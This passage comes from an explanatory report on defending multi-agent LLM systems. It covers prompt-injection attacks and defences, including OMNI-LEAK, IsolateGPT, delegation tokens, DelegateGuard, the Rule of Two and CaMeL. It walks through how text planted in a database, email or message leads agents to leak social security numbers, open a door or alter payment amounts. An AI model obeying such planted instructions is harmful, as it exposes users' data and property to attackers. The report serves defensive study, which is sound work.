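### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of permissions in a system with three agents. An orchestrator receives the user's question and divides the work. A database agent turns questions into database queries, and a notification agent writes and sends emails. Neither of these two knows that the other exists. The database has two tables about a company's employees, a public one that includes their departments and a private one that includes their social security numbers.

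The database agent's access depends on who is using the system. If the user isn't entitled to the private table, the agent can't read it or learn that it exists. An attacker without that right can't get the numbers by asking for them, even if clever wording persuades the model, because the model has no way to fetch them.

The numbers can still leave when someone with more rights asks an unrelated question.

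1. The attacker gets an instruction into a department name in the public table. A junior employee might be allowed to add entries, or a complaint from a customer might end up in a table automatically.
2. A privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text and follows it. It fetches the social security numbers, which this user's rights allow.
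4. Its answer to the orchestrator includes the numbers and a request to send them to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the notification agent, which sends the email.

As with ServiceNow's ticket agents, the access rules worked as designed. The person who asked was entitled to the data, but no rule covered where it went next.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten such texts, each in two versions, one that used knowledge of how the database was organised and one that did not. They ran every combination of these texts with five harmless questions and three database sizes ten times, which makes 3,000 runs for each of five models. An attack counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. The table gives the average number of questions per successful leak, rounded up, for database tables of 5, 20 and 100 rows.

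| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, no leak, no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

(For GPT-4.1 mini, the paper gives the last figure as 9 in one place and 13 in others. Its breakdown by type of attack fits only the 9.)

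The size of the database made no consistent difference. Naik and colleagues also conclude that hiding the database's structure adds little protection. This is true for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for GPT-4.1 the attacker needed about two to three times as many questions. Many failed attacks still disrupted the system. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the harmless questions correctly when the table was clean, but only 62% to 78% when it contained a planted text, so a user might notice something was wrong.

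Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak once in 3,000 runs, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. In a variant without a notification agent, the planted text called for copying the private numbers into the public table. There, the model leaked about once in every 9 to 12 questions when the attacker knew the database's structure. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training covered phishing, which led it to respond cautiously to an unfamiliar email address. If so, the model had learned to avoid leaking data by email in particular, and removing the email tool would have made the system less safe.

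When models were mixed, leaks depended heavily on which model read the planted text. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the numbers leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator received what looked like an ordinary request from another agent. With the roles reversed, there was no leak in four of the six settings, and at most one in 84 questions in the others. Even a careful orchestrator can't prevent a leak if the agent that reads the planted text leaves the signs of trouble out of its report.

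A low leak rate is only limited reassurance. Naik and colleagues calculate that a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, which seems to assume that each person asks one question per day. If so, the chance of at least one leak in five days is about 63%. The real chance is probably lower, because all five test questions were about departments, the field that held the planted text, and most questions in a company would not involve that field. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less resistant.

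### What isolation still achieves

Isolation remains useful, as tests of IsolateGPT show. Wu and colleagues designed it for assistants that run apps from many developers, some of whom may be dishonest. Such assistants usually load all the apps into one model's context, where one app's text can change how the model treats another. In one test, a ride-hailing app contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fares. An assistant without isolation added the $10. In IsolateGPT the instruction had no effect, because the competitor's app ran with a separate model that never received it.

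IsolateGPT gives every app its own process, model and memory. A central hub plans which apps to use for a request and relays all messages between them. The relay is a fixed program, so instructions in a message can't change how it works. If an app asks for help that the hub's plan does not include, the user sees a warning. Wu and colleagues aimed to keep damage from spreading to other apps, and did not try to stop a malicious email from misleading the mail app itself.

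Of 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take control of each other or steal data, 20.2% succeeded without isolation. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. Isolation also prevented mistakes that involved no attacker. Without it, the assistant gave a flight-booking app the details of a heart operation that the user had mentioned when making a doctor's appointment, while IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing them.

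These benefits came with slower responses and higher running costs. For about three quarters of requests, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than the system without isolation, but requests that needed several apps took about twice as long on average (65 seconds instead of 30). In a sample of requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

Ji and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with their own defence and confirmed that IsolateGPT protects well against instructions hidden in tool results. In one set of tests, these attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and less than 1% of the time against IsolateGPT. The researchers then planted instructions in a database that the system searches for background information, and found two gaps.

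The first gap was in the hub. Each app is isolated, but the planner that directs them is not, and it is also a language model. When the planted text reached the planner, it followed the text's instructions and, in a simulated home, opened the front door for a guest who had no right to enter.

The other gap was in the steps between apps. If the homeowner asked the assistant to read a message and then give a new guest access, the hub used an extra model, not attached to any app, for the intermediate work. IsolateGPT did not check this model's permissions closely. The planted text entered the model's context during the first step, and the model opened the door without any warning.

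| Intended harm | No isolation | IsolateGPT, text reaches the hub | IsolateGPT, text reaches the model for an app or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 50% | 51% | 3% |
| Physical | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Data security | 58% | 43% | 6% |

In the financial cases, isolation gave no protection once the text had reached the hub. The rates in the last column are far lower, but 3% to 6% is still high when a front door or a bank account is at risk.

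A second team found related problems. *ACE* (2025) points out that the hub plans from the apps' own descriptions without verifying them. Wu and colleagues had assumed that an app store would review the descriptions beforehand, so this objection is partly about whether that review can be trusted. According to *ACE*, the hub also passes the apps' outputs unchecked to a model that manages the remaining steps, so a malicious app can influence what happens after it has finished, whether or not a store reviewed its description.

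The two teams disagree about how much useful work isolation prevents. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT completed their test tasks as well as the system without isolation. On a different and larger set of tasks, Ji and colleagues found that it got only 37% of the steps right when a task needed two tools, compared with 79% for an unprotected agent, and that it mistook 18% of these harmless tasks for attacks. Each team was testing its own system against a rival or a baseline, and the tasks differed, so neither result is conclusive. But in the second set of tests, IsolateGPT did worst when tools had to work together, which is also when the hub has to judge whether a message between them belongs to the user's request.

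## How can delegated permissions be made narrower at each handover?

An agent that receives a task should be able to take an action only if the user may take it, the company lets that agent take it, and the task requires it. When the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the permissions it passes on can be no broader than its own. Isolation cannot stop a message from misleading the agent that receives it, but narrow permissions limit what that agent can then do.

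Write U for the user's rights, Cₖ for the company's limits on the k-th agent in the chain, and Tₖ for the scope of that agent's task. The rule is

A₁ = U ∩ C₁ ∩ T₁, and Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∩ Cₖ₊₁ ∩ Tₖ₊₁.

Ana may pay up to €500 at a time, the company lets its agents pay only approved suppliers, and the task covers this month's invoices. Each set Aₖ includes both what an agent may do itself and what it may pass on, because the orchestrator cannot use the bank but has to pass on permission to pay.

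Each of the three sets prevents a different failure. Without U, an agent with a shared service account pays €5,000 on Ana's behalf. Without T, ServiceNow's ticket agent could use an administrator's rights to copy a restricted ticket when its task was only to categorise a new one. Without C, an agent inherits everything its user can reach. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, argues against letting agents inherit this access in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, because agents find routes to a goal that nobody considered when granting the access.

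The rule applies only to actions on the user's behalf, so the company has to separately grant permissions for an agent's own work, such as making entries in a ledger that Ana cannot edit. The rule also covers only one chain at a time. Surapani and colleagues expect permissions to narrow along every chain in a well-formed system, but chains can merge, as when a payment agent works for both Ana and a director. The agent's host must then use the right permission for each payment.

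### Delegation and impersonation

The internet standards document *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines Token Exchange, an extension to the access standard OAuth for handovers. A program sends a token to an authorisation server (the service that issues tokens) and receives a different one for its next step.

Under the standard, the new token can support either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only Ana, so the bank cannot tell the payment agent from her. A delegation token names Ana as the subject and the payment agent as the actor, so the bank knows that the agent is acting for her. A program that sends only a token for Ana can get only an impersonation token. To get a delegation token, it must also send a token that identifies the agent, and even then, whether the new token records both Ana and the agent depends on the server's policy.

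An impersonation token can still be narrow, since the server may limit its scope or lifetime. But the bank can't set a lower limit for agents than for Ana, because it doesn't know that an agent is involved. For the same reason, it will log the payment as Ana's even if she never saw it.

A delegation token records the actor in a field called "act". If the orchestrator passes the task to the payment agent, the payment agent becomes the current actor and the orchestrator moves to a second "act" field nested inside the first. An investigator can read the whole chain from these fields, but the standard lets the bank base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. A bank that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse a payment on the grounds that a suspicious agent took part earlier.

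Token Exchange does not enforce the intersection rule either. It leaves the authorisation server to decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues warn that unless the server also checks who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. McGuinness (2026) argues in an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards also lack a consistent way to record actors across the different kinds of token.

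### Writing the limits into a token

OAuth traditionally expresses what a token allows as a scope, a short label such as "payments". That label is the same whether the payment is €420 to Birch or €500 to a stranger. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called "authorization_details" that holds structured data. Its main example is a bank transfer with an amount, a currency, a payee, an account number and a reference text. Another grants access to individual file paths, which would suit a reader agent that needs only one mail folder.

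Detailed permissions are harder to compare. The intersection rule requires checking whether a requested permission is smaller than an existing one, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standard method exists. Each service has to define its own comparison, because permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A mistake in that comparison can widen a permission at a handover that was meant to narrow it. Combinations can also allow more than the requester meant. A single entry that lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos" allows all four combinations, so a program that should only read contacts and only write photos needs two entries.

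### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With Token Exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server at every handover. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key, and whose output does not reveal the key. The issuer has a secret K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier).

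Whoever adds the i-th restriction computes

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

and passes on the text of all the restrictions with only the latest code. The receiver can add another restriction, because the latest code is all it needs as a key. To remove one, it would need the previous code, which it cannot work out. The service that checks the token knows K, so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the results. Biscuit, a later format, also lets holders add restrictions but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret that created it.

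Suppose the orchestrator holds a macaroon for payments up to €500. It can add "payee is Birch" and "amount is €420" before passing the token on, and the payment agent cannot remove either restriction. But the orchestrator can also pass on the original token, perhaps because of a forged email or a programming error, and the payment agent then receives the full permission. Macaroons and Biscuit both prevent a handover from widening a permission, but the holder is still responsible for narrowing it enough.

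### Tying a token to its holder

A token with narrow permissions may still work for anyone who holds it. Two standards tie a token to a private key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

*RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token. The bank compares this fingerprint with that of the certificate used on the connection and must refuse the request if they differ.

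Client certificates are awkward for some programs, such as those that run in a web browser. *RFC 9449* describes an alternative called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the client signs a small proof for each request. The proof covers the time, the web address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the token. It does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain a payment's amount and payee. A valid proof therefore shows that the sender had the right key, but not that the sender signed the details of a payment, such as €420 to Birch.

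Either method would stop the reader agent from using a token sent by the payment agent, as long as the payment agent's host keeps the private key out of the model's context. Neither would stop the payment agent itself from misusing the token. Fett and colleagues say that malicious code running inside a client can have requests signed with the client's key, and they treat this as outside DPoP's scope. A model misled by a forged email poses the same problem, because its host signs whatever payment it requests.

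### Paying Birch with narrow tokens

If the mail server and the bank accept tokens from the same authorisation server, combining these standards gives Ana's system three tokens. Ana's request becomes a grant, which the orchestrator can exchange but not use directly, because neither the bank nor the mail server accepts it. The reader agent receives a token for one mail folder.

| Field | Ana's grant | Reader agent's token |
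|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Actor | None yet; the orchestrator may become the actor | Reader agent, after the orchestrator |
| Accepted by | Authorisation server only | Mail server |
| Permission | Read the folder "Invoices"; pay approved suppliers up to €500 at a time | Read the folder "Invoices" |
| Valid for | Eight hours | One hour |
| Tied to | The orchestrator's certificate | The reader agent's certificate |

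Once the reader agent has reported the invoice, the orchestrator requests a token for the payment agent. It could look like this, with the certificate fingerprint and account number taken from the standards' own examples:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "aud": "https://bank.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
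  },
  "jti": "payment-0731",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "cnf": {
    "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2"
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "420.00" },
    "creditorName": "Birch Ltd",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
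    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1187"
  }]
}
```

The fields "iss" and "aud" identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The times "iat" and "exp" are 600 seconds apart, so the token is valid for ten minutes. "cnf" contains the certificate fingerprint, and "jti" is a serial number, which the bank can use to limit the token to one use. Jones and colleagues mention such a restriction but don't define a field for it, so the bank has to remember which serial numbers it has already accepted, and accept only one request if two copies arrive at the same moment.

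| Request to the bank | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €420 to Birch | Paid | Everything matches |
| €420 to another account | Refused | The account differs |
| €490 to Birch | Refused | The amount differs |
| €420 to Birch a second time | Refused | The serial number has been used |
| €420 to Birch after eleven minutes | Refused | The token has expired |
| €420 to Birch, from the reader agent with a copied token | Refused | The certificate differs |
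| €420 to Birch for goods that never arrived | Paid | Everything matches |

The last payment goes through because the token doesn't show whether Birch is owed the money. If Birch sends a false invoice for €420, the reader agent reports it accurately, the orchestrator requests the right token for it, and the bank finds that the payment matches the token.

The refusals also depend on where the values in the token came from. The orchestrator copied the payee, account and amount from the reader agent's report, which took them from an email. Suppose the email is forged and gives a stranger's account. If Ana's grant allowed payments of up to €500 to anyone, the authorisation server would issue an equally narrow token for the stranger's account, and the bank would pay. The attack fails here because the grant is limited to approved suppliers and the server has their account numbers from another source.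 The supplier list protects against errors made before the token is issued, which the token's own limits cannot catch.

A limit on each token doesn't limit the total paid across tokens. The orchestrator could still split a €620 invoice into two payments of €310 by requesting a token for each. To stop this, the authorisation server would have to add up related payments. Surapani and colleagues count such limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

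### A broker that issues a token for every handover

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared nine standards and token formats with eight requirements for delegation between agents and found that none met them all. They also found no standard way to issue, at each handover, a short-lived token with narrower permissions that is tied to the receiving agent and checked by software outside the model. They built a broker, a program that does this.

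The broker works as follows.

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a cryptographic credential for the program it runs as.
2. The user's grant becomes a token that lists what the agents may do.
3. When an agent hands on a task, the broker issues a new token to the receiver. The new token covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only with the receiver's identity.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the holder and the restrictions, and whether anyone has cancelled the token. No model takes part in this decision.
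5. The broker records the chain of delegation in a log.

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything a model outputs. They tested four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that makes an agent use permissions its task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent. The broker blocked all four, which had succeeded against a comparison system that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what was allowed.

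Their result for confused deputies holds only when the attacker's action lies outside the agent's token, because the broker can't block it otherwise. They define the threat as an attacker getting an agent to use its legitimate authority for an unintended purpose. The false Birch invoice fits that definition, but the broker would let the payment through because the agent's token covers it.

They also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach, using 2,000 random delegations in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared bearer token, the sub-agent could always reach all 8,100 actions, and with the broker it could reach 1.5 on average. Both figures follow largely from the set-up, because the bearer token covered everything and the broker's tokens covered only the subtask, which consisted of 1.5 actions on average. The test confirms that the broker enforces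 its tokens correctly and that a sub-agent's reach does not grow when a company adds more tools. A real company would see a smaller benefit if it issued broader tokens, for instance because it could not predict what a task would need.

A permission check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4 microseconds. A model takes from tenths of a second to several seconds to respond, so these steps add almost no delay. Running a broker as a separate service would add network delays and maintenance work.

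The broker also resisted eleven attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 randomly forged tokens, though the forgeries were a weak test because guessing a cryptographic signature practically never works. In a more informative test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity as well as the stolen token was able to use it, as the researchers had expected. Tying a token to its holder therefore protects it only as well as the system protects the holder's identity.

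The researchers used scripted agents instead of language models in these tests, because they wanted to test the limits on an agent regardless of what its model did. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so others cannot repeat the tests.

### Permissions tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) includes the reason for an action in the permission. The system puts a monitor between the agents and everything that can move data, including tools, shared memory and messages to other agents. A permission has seven parts, shown here with values for the payment agent.

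| Part | Value for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Holder | Payment agent |
| Purpose, p | "invoices/october/birch" |
| Labels of the data it may handle, L | Invoice details |
| Operations, O | Transmit |
| Destinations, S | Bank |
| Further handovers allowed, d | 0 |
| Revoked | No |

When an agent hands on a permission, the monitor creates a new one with parts p′, L′, O′, S′ and d′ only if p′ falls within p and

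L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d.

This is the intersection rule in a form a program can check. Tran-Truong and colleagues claim that every action that moves data has an unbroken chain of active permissions behind it. The chain starts with a grant from the user, no permission in it is wider than the one before, and the last one covers the action. The proof is short because the monitor checks these conditions whenever it creates a permission and again before every action.

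The claim holds only if the original grant is right. In one test, the researchers added one unnecessary destination to the grant, an outside web address that a developer might include for convenience. The monitor then allowed 30 of 45 attacks that it had otherwise blocked.

The parts are also less detailed than the fields of the bank token. This monitor classifies a payment order only as data going to the bank. It could refuse a payment to the wrong account only if the company defined each supplier's account as a separate destination.

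The researchers prove that even a correct grant has a limit. If a monitor ignores the content and amount of data in a message, and outsiders can see a permitted destination, an agent can send a secret there because the monitor cannot distinguish it from a harmless message to the same place. For example, the payment agent could copy something from Ana's mail into the reference text of Birch's payment, which is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. The token for Birch closes that channel because it fixes the text as "Invoice 1187", and a bank that checks this field is examining the content. But whoever requests the token can then choose the text.

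The tests show the same limit. The researchers set up five office tasks, such as sorting email and summarising a contract, and planted malicious instructions in what the agents read. One small language model followed the instructions in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, and the monitor blocked every resulting action. In longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks came from one task, in which an agent reviewed code and posted its comments publicly. The 20% leak rate equals the share of test runs that had a public destination, so it is a poor guide to other systems. When the researchers tested three more tasks with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded.

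They also wrote 26 attacks by an adversary who knew the rules and compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Labels on data, with rules for each destination | 3 | 0 |
| Filter for messages that contain the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

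By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of destinations. It did block ten further actions that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard's three leaks again involved public code comments. They were possible partly because the monitor in this test relied on labels declared by the agents, so an agent could present secret data as unlabelled. The design calls for the system that supplies the data to attach the labels, and for agents to be unable to remove them.

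### Can a program check a purpose stated in ordinary language?

DelegateGuard checks purposes by comparing text, without interpreting what it means. It accepts "contract.summarize/format" under "contract.summarize" because the longer text starts with the shorter one followed by a slash. The agent supplies the purpose of each action, so a payment agent that pays a false invoice can truthfully give its purpose as "invoices/october/birch". Tran-Truong and colleagues found that attackers gained nothing by inventing purposes, but only because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

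The comparison can also fail by refusing actions it should allow. When the researchers broadened the grant's purpose and changed nothing else, the monitor refused all 45 legitimate actions, although a broader purpose should allow more. The likely cause is that only a slash marks a sub-purpose, so the monitor does not count "contract.summarize" as part of "contract", though a reader would.

A language model could check whether an action fits a purpose written in ordinary words. For example, it could classify paying Birch as part of "pay this month's invoices" and emailing Ana's contacts as outside it. But the model would be vulnerable to the same kinds of deception as the agents it checks, especially if it has to read the email to decide. Its verdict could be an extra reason to refuse an action, but relying on it to permit one would give up the advantage of checks that do not depend on a model.

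A program can reliably check the parts of a purpose that someone has turned into definite conditions. For Ana's request, these could be an invoice date in October, a supplier on the approved list, an amount of at most €500 and an invoice number that the company has not paid before. Ana also means an invoice for money the company owes, but nothing in her request can show whether it owes Birch. The company could require a matching purchase order and a delivery note signed by a warehouse worker. A program could then refuse a bill for goods that never arrived, provided that no agent can edit these records. Requests such as "deal with anything urgent in my mailbox" are harder, because nobody can list the conditions before reading the mail.

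## How can reading untrusted content be separated from taking actions?

A token for one payment of €420 to Birch stops the payment agent from paying anyone else, but a model still determines what goes into the token. In Ana's system, that model relies on an email that a stranger may have written. A safer design has one part read the email and another decide what to do, and passes as little information as possible between them.

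*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's output, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent. An agent that reads strangers' mail should therefore not also decide what payments to make.

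Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agent and its defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do only certain kinds of task.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

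- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should not run unsupervised if it needs to read untrusted content, access private data, and change data or communicate externally, all without restarting from an empty context. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, so a spam email could make it forward private messages. A developer can keep out untrusted content by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or protect private data by running it without real data. The developer can also restrict what it sends by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

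Limiting who an assistant can email protects less than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if the assistant can email only people in the same organisation, an attacker can still use it to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

The rule also applies to each agent separately. Ana's reader agent has properties A and B, and her payment agent has B and C, so both pass, although together they have all three. Meta does advise developers to look for a complete path from A through B to C, and in Ana's system that path crosses two handovers.

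### Four patterns and what they rule out

In the simplest pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks from a fixed set of actions that a developer has written in advance, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. The result goes to the user and never returns to the model, so text in the result cannot influence it. Ana could ask such an agent to show her this month's invoices, but the agent could not read an invoice to find the amount.

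An agent can also plan its actions before reading untrusted content. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it commits to one call that reads the calendar and one that emails John. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a plan that only finds and moves files, which an injected instruction could still use to put sensitive files on a public drive.

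*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name, for example as the address for an email, and the program inserts the value only when it runs the tool.

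A model with tools can safely receive an answer whose format cannot contain an instruction, such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing an ordinary invoice. This works only if the model that emails the files to the accountants attaches them without reading them.

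| Pattern | What the model with tools reads | What planted text can still change | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | The user's request | Nothing the agent does | Any task in which the model must use a result |
| Planning before reading | The request, until the plan is complete | Values in the planned calls | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Two models | The request and the names of variables | The values of the variables | Tasks in which the planner must judge a text itself |
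| Typed values | The request and values in a fixed format | Which permitted value comes back | Passing on summaries, replies and other free text |

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines several of these patterns. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

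CaMeL has five parts.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts information from a text when the program asks for it.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits them.
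5. Before each tool call, policies check the arguments and their labels. A policy is a short Python function. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

Information-flow control means labelling data by origin and sensitivity and restricting where it may go. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but they describe data and do not work like the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term.

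For Ana's request, the planning model might write this program:

```python
for mail in get_mail(folder="Invoices", month="October"):
    invoice = reading_model(
        "Which supplier sent this invoice, and for how much?",
        mail,
        returns=Invoice,
    )
    pay(supplier=invoice.supplier, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The orchestrator's model does the planning here, and the program is complete before the interpreter fetches any email. The reader agent becomes the reading model and loses its access to the mailbox, because the interpreter fetches each email and passes it to the reader.

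The planning model has to write code for data it will never see, so it needs to know the format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its structure. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before they could test CaMeL.

### What a forged email can still change

Suppose the type "Invoice" has only two fields, a supplier from the company's approved list and a sum. The payment tool takes the account number from the company's own records and refuses sums above €500. The forged Birch email from the earlier attack can then do much less damage.

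| What the email tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Have Ana's mail sent to a stranger | Fails, because the program contains no such step |
| Redirect the payment to a stranger's account | Fails, because the account number does not come from the email |
| Change how the model reads the genuine invoice | Fails, because the model reads each email separately |
| Raise the sum from €420 to €490 | Succeeds, and Birch receives €70 too much |
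| Name a different approved supplier | Succeeds, and that supplier receives the money |
| Claim a debt that does not exist | Succeeds, once for every such email |

A stranger gains little from any of this because the money can only go to approved suppliers, but a dishonest supplier, or someone working with one, could still profit.

The sum can still carry a short secret to the payee, but a free-text field could carry far more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a quarantined model that drafts a reply could hide private data in it as invisible characters, so the user could read the whole draft without noticing them.

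### Does changing an argument defeat CaMeL?

Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in their simulated smart home and concluded that an attacker can bypass it. The homeowner asks the agent to let her daughter in and says that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access to the front door. But the attacker has added a different ID to the message, along with an instruction to the model to forget everything else. The plan still runs as written, so the attacker gets access.

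This attack changes an argument and leaves the plan intact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already acknowledged that planning first does not prevent this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise explains that using two models protects the choice of actions but does not guarantee anything about the data in them, which is why CaMeL adds labels and policies. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), such an attack can alter only the value of a variable, which CaMeL's capability system is designed to control.

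The test therefore counts against CaMeL as a whole only if a data policy was protecting the door. Ji and colleagues mention no such policy when they describe the attack, and the result is what one would expect without one. The result shows that separating planning from reading is not enough on its own, but it does not show that CaMeL's policies fail.

It is less clear which policy would have helped. A rule against using IDs from messages would have blocked the attacker's ID, but also the daughter's, which the homeowner wanted the agent to take from the message. A rule based on the sender would fail if the attacker can add text to the daughter's message. The interpreter could check the ID against a list of family members, but then the homeowner would hardly need the message. The remaining option is to ask the homeowner to confirm the ID.

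Ana's payments raise the same problem. The supplier list determines which accounts may be paid, but the amount usually comes from the emailed invoice. A policy that rejected every amount taken from an email would stop the company from paying anyone this way.

### What the data policies cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much useful work CaMeL's policies prevent. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads during simulated tasks. They ran CaMeL with its policies off and on, and compared it with Randori, their own agent, which always enforces rules on data. The table covers the two models they used with both systems.

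| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

(CaMeL's totals for attacks are lower because some of its runs did not finish.)

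Turning the policies on reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half and prevented attacks that had succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs. The benchmark probably understates the benefit of the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that would not appear in a plan for the task, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop it. An attacker who knows the likely plan and targets one argument, as in the smart home, may succeed more often.

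Two of CaMeL's five failures had a different cause. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The program was complete before the file was read, but the file's text determined which tools ran. Fixing a plan in advance therefore offers little protection if the plan includes every possible action.

Randori keeps more of its usefulness because its planning model can make exceptions before it sees any data. For Ana's request, the model could let the sum in an invoice set the payment amount. Without such exceptions, Randori running on MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks instead of 31.

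Randori also tests its program on an imitation of the bank until the code works, and only then runs it on the real bank. CaMeL corrects its programs during the real task, so if a program fails after it has paid Birch, the corrected version may pay Birch again.

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker has replaced. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation also involved this case, and that CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats they set out to prevent. As with the false Birch invoice, labels cannot show whether what the document says is true.

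### Gaps in the labels

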